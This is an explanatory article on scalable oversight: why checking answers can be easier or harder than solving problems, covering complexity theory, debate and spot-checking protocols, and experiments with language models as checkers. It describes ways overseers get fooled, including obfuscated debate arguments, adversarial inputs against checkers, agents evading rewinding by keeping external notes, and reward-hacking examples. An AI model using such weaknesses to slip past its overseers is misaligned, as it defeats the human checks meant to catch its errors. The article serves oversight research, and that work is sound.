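# Difficulty of solving a problem versus difficulty of supervising or verifying its answer

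## What is the difference between solving a problem and supervising its answer?

Solving a problem and supervising its answer are different tasks, and either can be hard while the other is easy. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 270-digit number takes years of computer time, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Someone can invent a diet in a minute, but doctors may need years to find out whether it helps people. The distinction matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because people train AI systems partly by judging their answers, and the systems increasingly work on problems their judges could not solve.

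A large language model, such as those behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. Its developers then train it to give the kinds of answers they want. According to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), current methods mostly rely on two kinds of human help: demonstrations, in which people write good answers for the model to imitate, and feedback, in which people judge the model's answers. Because human judgments are slow to collect, developers often use a batch of them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then use its scores to rank the first model's answers or to train that model. If the human judges regularly accept a certain kind of persuasive wrong answer, training will make that kind of answer more common. An AI system's overseer is the person, model or team whose judgments are used to train or evaluate it.

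Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that is time-consuming or difficult for people to assess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The designer cares how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug would do well on the quick check but badly on the thorough inspection. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a limited number of thorough evaluations with frequent quick checks. As a first experiment, they proposed showing a simple learning agent its reward on a random 10% of its attempts, to see whether it would learn nearly as well as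 an agent that saw its reward every time.

In that version, the designer can evaluate the work, but doing so takes too many resources to do often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun, et al., 2022) shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More hours of inspection might not help there, since an overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge can still reach the wrong verdict however long she looks. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for both problems.

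### Producing, labelling and judging

In a mathematics competition, a contestant has to produce an answer to a hard problem. Someone using that problem as training data has to write down the correct answer so that a model can learn from it. A marker has to say whether the contestant's answer is right.

Solving difficulty is how much skill, time or computation it takes to produce a correct answer. Labelling difficulty is how hard it is to supply a correct training label, which depends on the kind of label. If the label is the answer itself, the labeller usually has to solve the problem, so labelling is about as hard as solving. If the label is a verdict on someone else's answer, the labeller has to judge that answer. Checking difficulty is how much time an overseer needs to judge a candidate answer (one submitted for judgment) right or wrong, and how often the overseer errs. Supervision difficulty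 covers both labelling difficulty and checking difficulty.

A person can write a label from scratch without solving the problem if they built the problem from its answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of choosing two 1,000-digit primes, multiplying them and asking someone else to recover them. The person who set the problem already knows the answer, but finding it is practically impossible for everyone else. Few of the questions that people want AI systems to answer are built from a known answer, and people who ask for a cure for a disease, for example, don't already have one.

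All of these difficulties depend on who is doing the task. A chemist may need only a minute to mark a chemistry answer that a lawyer could not mark in a week, so the description "hard to check" is incomplete unless we also know who is checking and what resources they have.

### Four combinations, and a case in between

Solving and checking can each be easy or hard, which gives four combinations.

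| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to produce** | A short sum, such as 17 + 26 | A new diet |
| **Hard to produce** | The prime factors of a large number | A long research argument |

The short sum needs little comment: an overseer who doubts the answer can do the sum again in a few seconds.

In a recent example from factoring, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number that had been a public challenge for years. Weis found them in September 2026 with the help of Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). (A GPU-year is the work one graphics processor does in a year.) Anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors. A reader can check the last three digits by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 times 489 is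 449,391, which ends in 391, as the challenge number does. Some wrong pairs would also pass this three-digit test, but none would pass the full multiplication.

"Hard" here means hard using published methods. Nobody has proved that factoring must take so much work. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, is still unsolved. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms (Anthropic, 2026).

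The diet example comes from AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei notes that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this benefits a general population would take years. The example fits its cell only on a loose reading of "produce", because solving difficulty concerns correct answers, and proposing a diet that works may be very hard. Another of Wei's examples fits the strict definition better: fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. If the writer knows the subject well and the statements are true, she has produced a correct answer with little effort, but an overseer who does not know the subject still has to look up each claim.

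Safety researchers worry most about supervising long research arguments. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider an argument that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own, based on a large body of studies, many of them carried out by AI systems. Suppose ten studies each give some evidence that the system is safe. If they are independent, the case is strong, but if they all rest on the same false assumption about how such systems work, the evidence from all ten fails. The reviewer therefore has to judge both each study and how far their possible errors are correlated, and there is no simple test for either. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria of success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. The flawed judgment matters more than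 the lack of clear criteria, because people can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they reliably recognise pictures of buses, though they would struggle to write down exactly what makes a picture one of a bus.

Some tasks take about as much effort to check as to solve. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where confirming the sum means working through the same 900 columns as computing it. Checking can be slightly quicker when the sum is wrong, because the overseer can reject it at the first wrong digit. Wei also includes some data-processing programs, since understanding another person's code well enough to trust it can take as long as writing it from scratch.

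Most of Wei's examples, however, are easier to check than to solve. A sudoku or a crossword takes many trials to fill in but little time to check. An answer that has to be pieced together from hundreds of websites may take only a quick search to check. Wei derives a "verifier's law" from such cases: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI systems to do it. One example is less convincing. Wei says that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. But a layperson can see only that the photographs load, not whether the site leaks passwords, so the check is no longer quick if "working properly" includes security. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends partly on how much the overseer requires of a correct one.

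### The cost of a verdict and the two ways it can be wrong

The difficulty of checking an answer depends on how much effort the check takes and how often the overseer gets it wrong, and neither measure means much without the other. An overseer who glances at each answer for five seconds may be wrong half the time, while the same person with an afternoon and a library may hardly ever be wrong. On some tasks, extra time does not improve accuracy because the overseer lacks the necessary knowledge.

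An overseer can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. To count these errors, a researcher needs the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict or answer, known independently of the overseer. Suppose an overseer judges 100 candidate answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. She accepts 54 of the correct answers and rejects 28 of the wrong ones. Her true positive rate, the share of correct answers she accepts, is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Her true negative rate, the share of wrong answers she rejects, is 28 out of 40, or 70%.

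A single accuracy figure would hide the difference. This overseer gives the right verdict on 82 of the 100 answers. A colleague who accepts every answer unread would be right 60 times, and would be right 90 times if 90 of the answers were correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an experimental study of language models as checkers, therefore reports the true positive and true negative rates separately, along with their average, called balanced accuracy. The overseer's balanced accuracy is 80%. The colleague's is 50% on any batch that mixes right and wrong answers, because accepting everything gives a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero.

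The two rates also explain how a problem that is hard to solve can undermine supervision even when each answer is no harder to check. In the batch above, the careful overseer accepts 66 answers, of which 12 are wrong, or fewer than one in five. Suppose she now checks 100 answers to a much harder problem, which the model gets right only 10 times, and her rates stay the same. She accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and 27 of the 90 wrong ones, so three-quarters of the answers she accepts are wrong. A model trained on those answers would learn mostly errors.

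### What an answer key changes

Some of the work of checking can happen in advance. Wei notes that checking a proposed final answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key. Similarly, a good set of test cases for a programming exercise is quick to run, whereas reading the code is tedious. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous ones would settle many answers, but the checker would still have to look up obscure players.

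With an answer key, a grader can mark both right and wrong answers with almost no effort and close to 100% accuracy on each. Solving the problem takes the contestant as much skill and time as before, since she cannot see the key. Someone must first solve the problem or construct it from a known answer, but the resulting key can then be used to mark any number of attempts. There is no key for a problem whose answer nobody knows.

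Experiments on oversight rely on answer keys that the overseer cannot see. Zhou and colleagues used 2,347 mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to score the models that checked solutions, but those models were given only the problem and a candidate solution. Checking the same problem was therefore trivial for the researchers and possibly very hard for the models. An answer key can still miss faulty reasoning, because Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct when its final answer matches the known one.

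A certificate is extra evidence, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. The overseer does not need to have it beforehand. Proving that a very large number is prime can take a great deal of computation, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* describes certificates of primality that whoever did the computation can give to others, who can verify them quickly.

For much of the work that scalable oversight concerns, overseers have neither an answer key nor a certificate they can check. They may still hope that a model trained on problems they can supervise will also do well on problems they can't. Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model performs on hard problems after training only on easy ones, which the overseer can label correctly. Weak-to-strong generalization is how far a strong model exceeds a weaker supervisor after training on that supervisor's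 labels. These labels may cover hard problems too, but some of them are wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) sums up the question as whether weak oversight can control strong systems.

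## When is checking provably easier than solving?

Computer scientists compare problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets larger. They call a method quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by four or eight. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n is not quick, because one extra item doubles the work.

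P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300. A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate. "Is this number prime?" is an example, because a divisor other than 1 and the number itself proves that it isn't.

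Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly needs no certificate to check the answer. The unsolved P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. According to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime.

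A proof that P and NP differ would have limited implications for oversight, because NP by definition contains only problems whose answers have short certificates. The proof would show that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, but not how often the answers people care about come with such certificates. Fortnow adds that the formal and practical questions could have different answers. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle every case that matters in practice.

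The presumed gap between solving and checking may already have narrowed. A standard test problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method can reduce that exponent to an arbitrarily small fraction of n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude each claim in recent preprints to have refuted the hypothesis. If they are right, the hypothesis can no longer be used to show how much harder solving is than checking. Solving 3-SAT may still take more steps than any fixed power of n, while checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the conditions.

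### Multiplying matrices and checking the product

Checking is provably easier than solving for matrix multiplication. A matrix here is a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices, A and B, is to combine each row of A with each column of B. Each of the n² entries in the product takes n multiplications, for a total of n³. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications.

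Suppose someone claims that a third matrix, C, is the product. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without multiplying A by B. The overseer tosses a coin n times to make a column r of random 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies C by r. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications of numbers, and each round does this three times, so a round takes about three million when n = 1,000.

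A correct C always passes, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the overseer catches the error. She also catches it if r is (1, 1), but misses it if r is (1, 0) or (0, 0), because the second entry of r is then 0 and the column with the error doesn't affect Cr.

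The same reasoning covers larger matrices with any number of errors. Suppose one entry of C is off by some amount d, and the overseer has tossed every coin except the one for that entry's column. In that entry's row, the gap between A(Br) and Cr is some number s if the last coin gives 0, and s plus or minus d if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely results exposes the error.

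A wrong product has at most one chance in 1,048,576 of passing 20 independent rounds. The rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of what the schoolbook method needs. This overseer has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate above 99.9999%, and she never learns what the correct product is. She must keep her coin tosses secret until C is fixed, because someone who knew r in advance could choose a wrong C whose errors cancel out.

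Some methods multiply matrices faster than the schoolbook one, so Freivalds' check should be compared with the fastest possible method. The time that method takes grows as n raised to a power called the exponent of matrix multiplication. The best upper bound on the exponent was about 2.371 until October 2026, when OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 (*Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, 2026). If the exponent had turned out to be 2, as many researchers conjectured, multiplying would have taken hardly longer than writing down the entries, and Freivalds' check would have saved almost no time on large matrices. In November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also a lower bound. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is "not far".

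Checking a large enough product therefore provably takes less computation than computing it, though the saving is smaller than the schoolbook figures imply. The ratio of n to the power 9/4 to n² is the fourth root of n, which is under 6 when n = 1,000. The saving also requires a check that uses randomness. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) establishes that, for real matrices, a check without randomness has the same exponent as multiplication itself. An overseer who will not accept even a one-in-a-million risk of error therefore loses the advantage, at least in the exponent.

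### Finding a tour and ruling one out

A travelling salesman wants to know whether any route through 20 cities and back home is shorter than 1,000 km. If the answer is yes, such a route serves as a certificate. An overseer checks that it visits every city, adds up the 20 distances and compares the total with 1,000 km.

If the answer is no, no single route can prove it. The claim is that every round trip through the 20 cities is at least 1,000 km long, and there are about 61 quadrillion of them. Clever methods can rule out many at once, and a modern computer can settle a case this small. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that would be short for every large map without a route under the limit. The problem "Is there a route under 1,000 km?" is in NP, and most theorists doubt that it is in co-NP.

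The same overseer may therefore find one answer to a question easy to check and the opposite answer very hard. The difficulty also depends on how the task is worded. If a model offers a route of 940 km, she can confirm that it meets the limit, but if the model also claims that no shorter route exists, she has to rule out a shorter one among the 61 quadrillion possible routes. Many safety claims are of this second kind, such as the claim that a plan contains no hidden message or that a system will not misbehave on any input.

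For some yes-or-no questions, either answer has a short certificate. For example, someone can prove that a number has a divisor between 1 and a million by giving the divisor, or prove that it has none by giving all the number's prime factors, with the certificates of primality described earlier. Finding those factors may take years, but checking either answer is quick.

### Is checking easier in general?

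The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw too broad a lesson from P and NP. His counterexample is the problem of writing a computer program that halts, or eventually finishes running. This is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts, so checking an answer is impossible in general.

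The counterexample refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it compares two unequal jobs, because the writer can choose any program while the checker must handle whatever program she is given. A commenter gave a more ordinary example with the same structure. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who made the number could prove this at once by revealing the primes, which serve as a certificate.

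One reply to Wentworth was that an overseer can send back an answer she cannot judge. The commenter compared the task to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile that exceeds six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch would take delicate instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. She can ask for a different program without settling whether those axioms are consistent.

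This overseer accepts a lower true positive rate to protect her true negative rate, since she rejects correct answers along with wrong ones whenever she can't tell them apart. This does little harm when plainly correct answers are plentiful, as they are for sand piles and halting programs. It doesn't help when every correct answer to a question is hard to check, because she would then reject everything.

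Another reply was that the overseer should demand a proof along with the program. A commenter pointed out that it is undecidable in general whether a program computes a given function, but checking a proof that it does is routine. For a program that halts, the proof can be the number of steps it takes, which the overseer checks by running it for that long. The number may be too large for her to do this, in which case she can again send the program back. This answers the halting example but changes the task, since the writer now has to produce both a program and a proof, which may be much harder than producing the program alone. For work such as a business plan or a poem, nobody knows what a complete proof of quality would look like.

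A more technical reply was that verifying is never harder than solving if we can choose any proof system. If some procedure solves every case of a yes-or-no problem, we can define a "proof" as a blank page and "checking" it as running the procedure, so that checking takes exactly as much computation as solving. The argument is valid, and is just the observation that P lies inside NP. But it applies only if the checker can run the procedure and trusts it. When an overseer supervises a model on problems beyond her own ability, the only such procedure she has is the model, and running it again would only repeat the answer she is trying to check. The argument is also about deciding a given case, whereas Wentworth's example is about producing an object with some property.

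A reply defending the post focused on adversaries rather than borderline cases. A checker has to work on every input, and an opponent can search for inputs on which it fails, including ones that look clear to the overseer. Being able to say "try again" doesn't protect her in those cases, because she sees no reason to say it. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and catching fraud is easier than committing it, only because reviewers and investigators aren't expected to catch everything.

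The commenter who had suggested "try again" answered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, and that once somebody has found a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly. The commenter asked for examples of a software vulnerability that remains hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. For that reason, a lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. But researchers can look for them where ground truth is available, since someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system.

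Another commenter suggested that the two sides were defending different claims, both probably true. One is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one. The other is that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. In the tour problem, the first claim explains why it is hard to show that no short route exists, and the second explains why it is easy to check a short route that someone has found. An overseer can therefore rely on other people or other AI systems to point out flaws, but she cannot conclude that an answer is sound because nobody has pointed one out. People disagree about how much this matters for delegating research or buying products.

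### Questioning a stronger solver

An overseer can learn more by asking questions that the solver can't predict than by only reading what the solver hands over. Suppose a friend insists that two brands of cola taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You toss a coin out of her sight to decide which one to pour, ask her to name it, and repeat this 20 times. If the colas taste the same to her, she has a half chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a million chance of being right all 20 times. So if she gets them all right, you can be convinced that the colas taste different even though you can't taste the difference yourself.

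In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim through a conversation. The rules must ensure that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and that no prover can convince her of a false one except with small probability. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that such conversations can settle any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. That includes everything in NP and co-NP. So a strong enough prover could convince a weak verifier that no route under 1,000 km exists, even though nobody knows how to write a short certificate for it.

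The classical theorem has two drawbacks for overseeing AI. The prover may need far more computing power than any real machine has, and the task must be a precise mathematical procedure that both sides can inspect. Much of what people want from AI depends on human judgment, which nobody can write out as a formula. Theorists represent this judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A proof system "relativizes" if it still works whatever the box contains, and the proof system behind IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

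Debate is a way around this. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. If one debater claims that no route under 1,000 km exists, the other can win by producing one, so the judge only has to add up the distances on that route. Longer debates handle claims with more layers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large software change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, the critic disputes one call to an outside library, and they end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

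Irving and his co-authors proved that, with ideal debaters and human judgment as the oracle, this procedure covers the same large class of problems as interactive proofs. But the result depends on debaters having unlimited computing power, so that the honest side can find any flaw in an argument.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Beth Barnes, about a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and he loses if he challenges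 the wrong one.

Such an argument is called obfuscated. It leaves the overseer worse off than an ordinary hard problem would, because the dishonest debater made an easy question hard by the way she divided it up. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had emerged in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the mistake. In their version, a prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another, but does not have to pick out a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge. Alice earns points if she is right about the direction of Bob's errors.

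In the prime number example, suppose that exactly one of 100 ranges contains the smaller factor, and that neither player knows which. Bob can give each of Alice's subclaims a 99% chance of being true, while giving the claim that all 100 are true no chance. To beat him, Alice would have to find a range for which 99% is badly wrong, which would require locating the factor. Since she can't do that, she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

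The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can expect a positive score against any Bob if she can answer every subquestion her argument raises and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Second, a Bob who uses not too much more compute than a dishonest Alice can hold her average score to a limit set by the share of questions she answers correctly, even if her argument is unstable. Together these imply that Alice answers almost all questions correctly in a suitable equilibrium of the game, where she has chosen her best strategy knowing that Bob will respond with his. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this equilibrium.

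An argument is stable to degree ρ if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two-thirds of the studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 20 essential steps, ρ is 20, because each step adds its own chance of changing the conclusion.

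A higher ρ lowers the score guaranteed to an honest Alice, which falls by a factor of ρ with every level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is only 1/256. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, by a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice has to divide her argument into just a few parts at a time. The protocol errs on the side of safety and rejects a true answer if Alice has no stable argument for it, so some correct work will fail. Stability was hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and repaired.

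### Trusting neither debater

Debate assumes that one of the two systems will argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask what an overseer can do with a single prover she does not trust. Earlier work proved that no proof system of this kind can handle every task that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the overseer saves no work because she has to check each one.

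Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is robust, meaning the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one of their protocols, the prover carries out the whole task and records every question that called for human judgment, along with its answer. It sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents the prover from altering the record later. It then proves that the recorded answers, if correct, lead to the claimed result. The overseer picks entries at random and asks a person those questions.

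For a robust task, the result can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the entries are false, so a modest sample will probably include a false entry. The protocol samples 2/ε entries. If ε is 1%, that means 200 human judgments, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million, and the chance of missing every false entry is below 14%. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance further.

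It is less clear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. In a contract with 100 passages, changing the verdict on one passage changes the verdict on the whole contract, so ε has to be below 1%, and the overseer would need more than 200 spot checks to avoid reading 100 passages. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority view. But if five people judge each passage, three changed votes out of 500 can still alter the result, and the number of spot checks rises above 330. Sampling works well when a false conclusion requires many errors, but the adversary in the discussion of Wentworth's post needs only one.

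A second result of Chen and colleagues does not require robustness. It instead requires the oracle's answers to follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a single random query is enough to expose a false record. A standard method can encode a database as such a polynomial, but there is no reason to think that human judgment follows one.

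*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness assumption and reduces the work of checking. An overseer who runs an AI system on her own machine can save and restore its state, so she can ask a question, rewind the system to the moment before she asked, and ask another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint, which is an advantage now that AI systems are finding weaknesses in cryptography.

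Their theorem limits the chance of accepting a wrong result to one in three per run, and further runs reduce it. In a test they set the limit at 2⁻⁴⁰ and used a simple program that recognises handwritten digits from a few pixels as a stand-in for the human judge. The largest computation called this program about 67 million times. The overseer needed to call it about 76 times, and her check took an eighth as long as repeating the computation would have. These figures exclude a one-time step in which she processes a description of the entire computation, so the saving depends on using the same procedure for many inputs. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind, as an AI agent with internet access might.

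All these protocols treat the human oracle's answers as the truth. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of question, as reviewers might when a set of safety studies shares a false assumption, an honest prover will reproduce their mistake. The single-prover protocols also require the overseer to have a description of the computation she wants done, even if she is too slow to carry it out. For example, she might write instructions for reviewing a million documents and want to know whether the AI followed them. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that have no such instructions because nobody knows how to perform them.

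## What makes one answer harder to check than another?

The proofs in the previous section assume the judge's answers are correct. Real overseers make mistakes, more often on some answers than on others. Researchers have mostly studied this by having language models check one another's work on problems with known answers. Models are imperfect stand-ins for human overseers, but they can make hundreds of thousands of judgments, so researchers can vary one factor at a time.

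Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, each as both a solver and a checker. Fourteen were open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 standard test sets and consisted of mathematics problems from grade-school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 problems in logic, reading and science.

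Every model attempted every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate across models, where a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that were correct. A problem that the average model gets right on 58 of its 64 attempts scores about 0.9 and counts as easy, while one it gets right on only 6 scores about 0.1 and counts as hard. This score measures only how hard a problem is to solve, so whether harder problems also have answers that are harder to check is a separate question.

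The checkers then judged eight of each solver's attempts at each problem, four correct and four wrong where there were enough of both. Each checker wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Harder problems and stronger solvers

On harder problems, the checkers accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, but their detection of wrong answers followed no consistent trend. This held in all three subject areas, and again in mathematics when Zhou and colleagues added a 235-billion-parameter model and reworded the instructions to the checkers. So a problem that is harder to solve is also harder to check, but only in that the overseer is more likely to reject a correct answer.

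Changing the solver had nearly the opposite effect. As the solvers got stronger, the checkers accepted slightly more of the correct answers and caught far fewer of the wrong ones. The large model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each solver, so the checkers faced the same problems whichever model had produced the answers.

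Part of that fall may come from Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B having the same developer, since they may be prone to the same errors. Zhou and colleagues mention another group's finding that checking works especially well between models of different families. But a shared developer can't explain all of the fall, because the true negative rate fell with solver strength for nearly every checker, including those from other developers.

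Two of the paper's worked cases suggest an explanation. In the first, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. What is the chance that the bags end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour Alice sent over, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, as the checker, also counted six balls and two favourable ones, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

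Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, but their own solution is more likely to be wrong on hard problems. To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's verdicts on samples of 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. In 39.1% of its mistaken rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made an error in its own solution. Most of these rejections therefore had some other cause, and the count relies on one model's reading of another's reasoning.

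The second case compares two wrong answers to the same problem. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the problem asks for the chance that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick an odd prime, which happens in 25 of the 36 possible cases, or if both pick 2, which happens in one, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added all of them together, including the odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 itself and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both players pick 2, but made no other error and reached 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer.

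The checker in this example could solve the problem. Llama's mistake prompted it to do so, but GPT-4o's did not. Zhou and colleagues tested the same idea on 98,782 wrong answers, using a model to look for self-contradictions, slips in arithmetic or basic facts, and missing final answers. Stronger solvers made fewer of these surface errors. Even without being trained to deceive, a model that improves tends to stop making the mistakes that are easy to spot, so its remaining mistakes are harder to catch on average.

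### What a checker's approval is worth

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and assume that the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones. (The 95% is an assumption made for illustration, but the true negative rates are the ones Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B.)

| | Weaker solver (Llama-3.1-8B) | Stronger solver (Qwen3-32B) |
|---|---|---|
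| True negative rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Correct answers accepted | 475 | 475 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 415 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 53% |

Without checking, half the answers would be correct. Checking raises that to 75% for the weaker solver but only 53% for the stronger one, which is hardly worth the effort.

For any mix of right and wrong answers, a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the true positive rate divided by one minus the true negative rate. Here that factor is 0.95/0.32, or about 3, for the weaker solver and 0.95/0.83, or about 1.14, for the stronger one. In practice, a stronger solver is also right more often. If 80% of its answers are correct, the odds are 4 to 1 before the check and about 4.6 to 1 after it, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct. An overseer who looked only at that 82% might credit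 the checker for accuracy that came almost entirely from the solver.

The checker's rejections are more reliable than its acceptances. In the example with 500 correct answers, the checker rejects 110 of the stronger solver's answers, and 85 of those are wrong. An overseer could reasonably send those 110 for a closer look, but she would still miss 415 other wrong answers.

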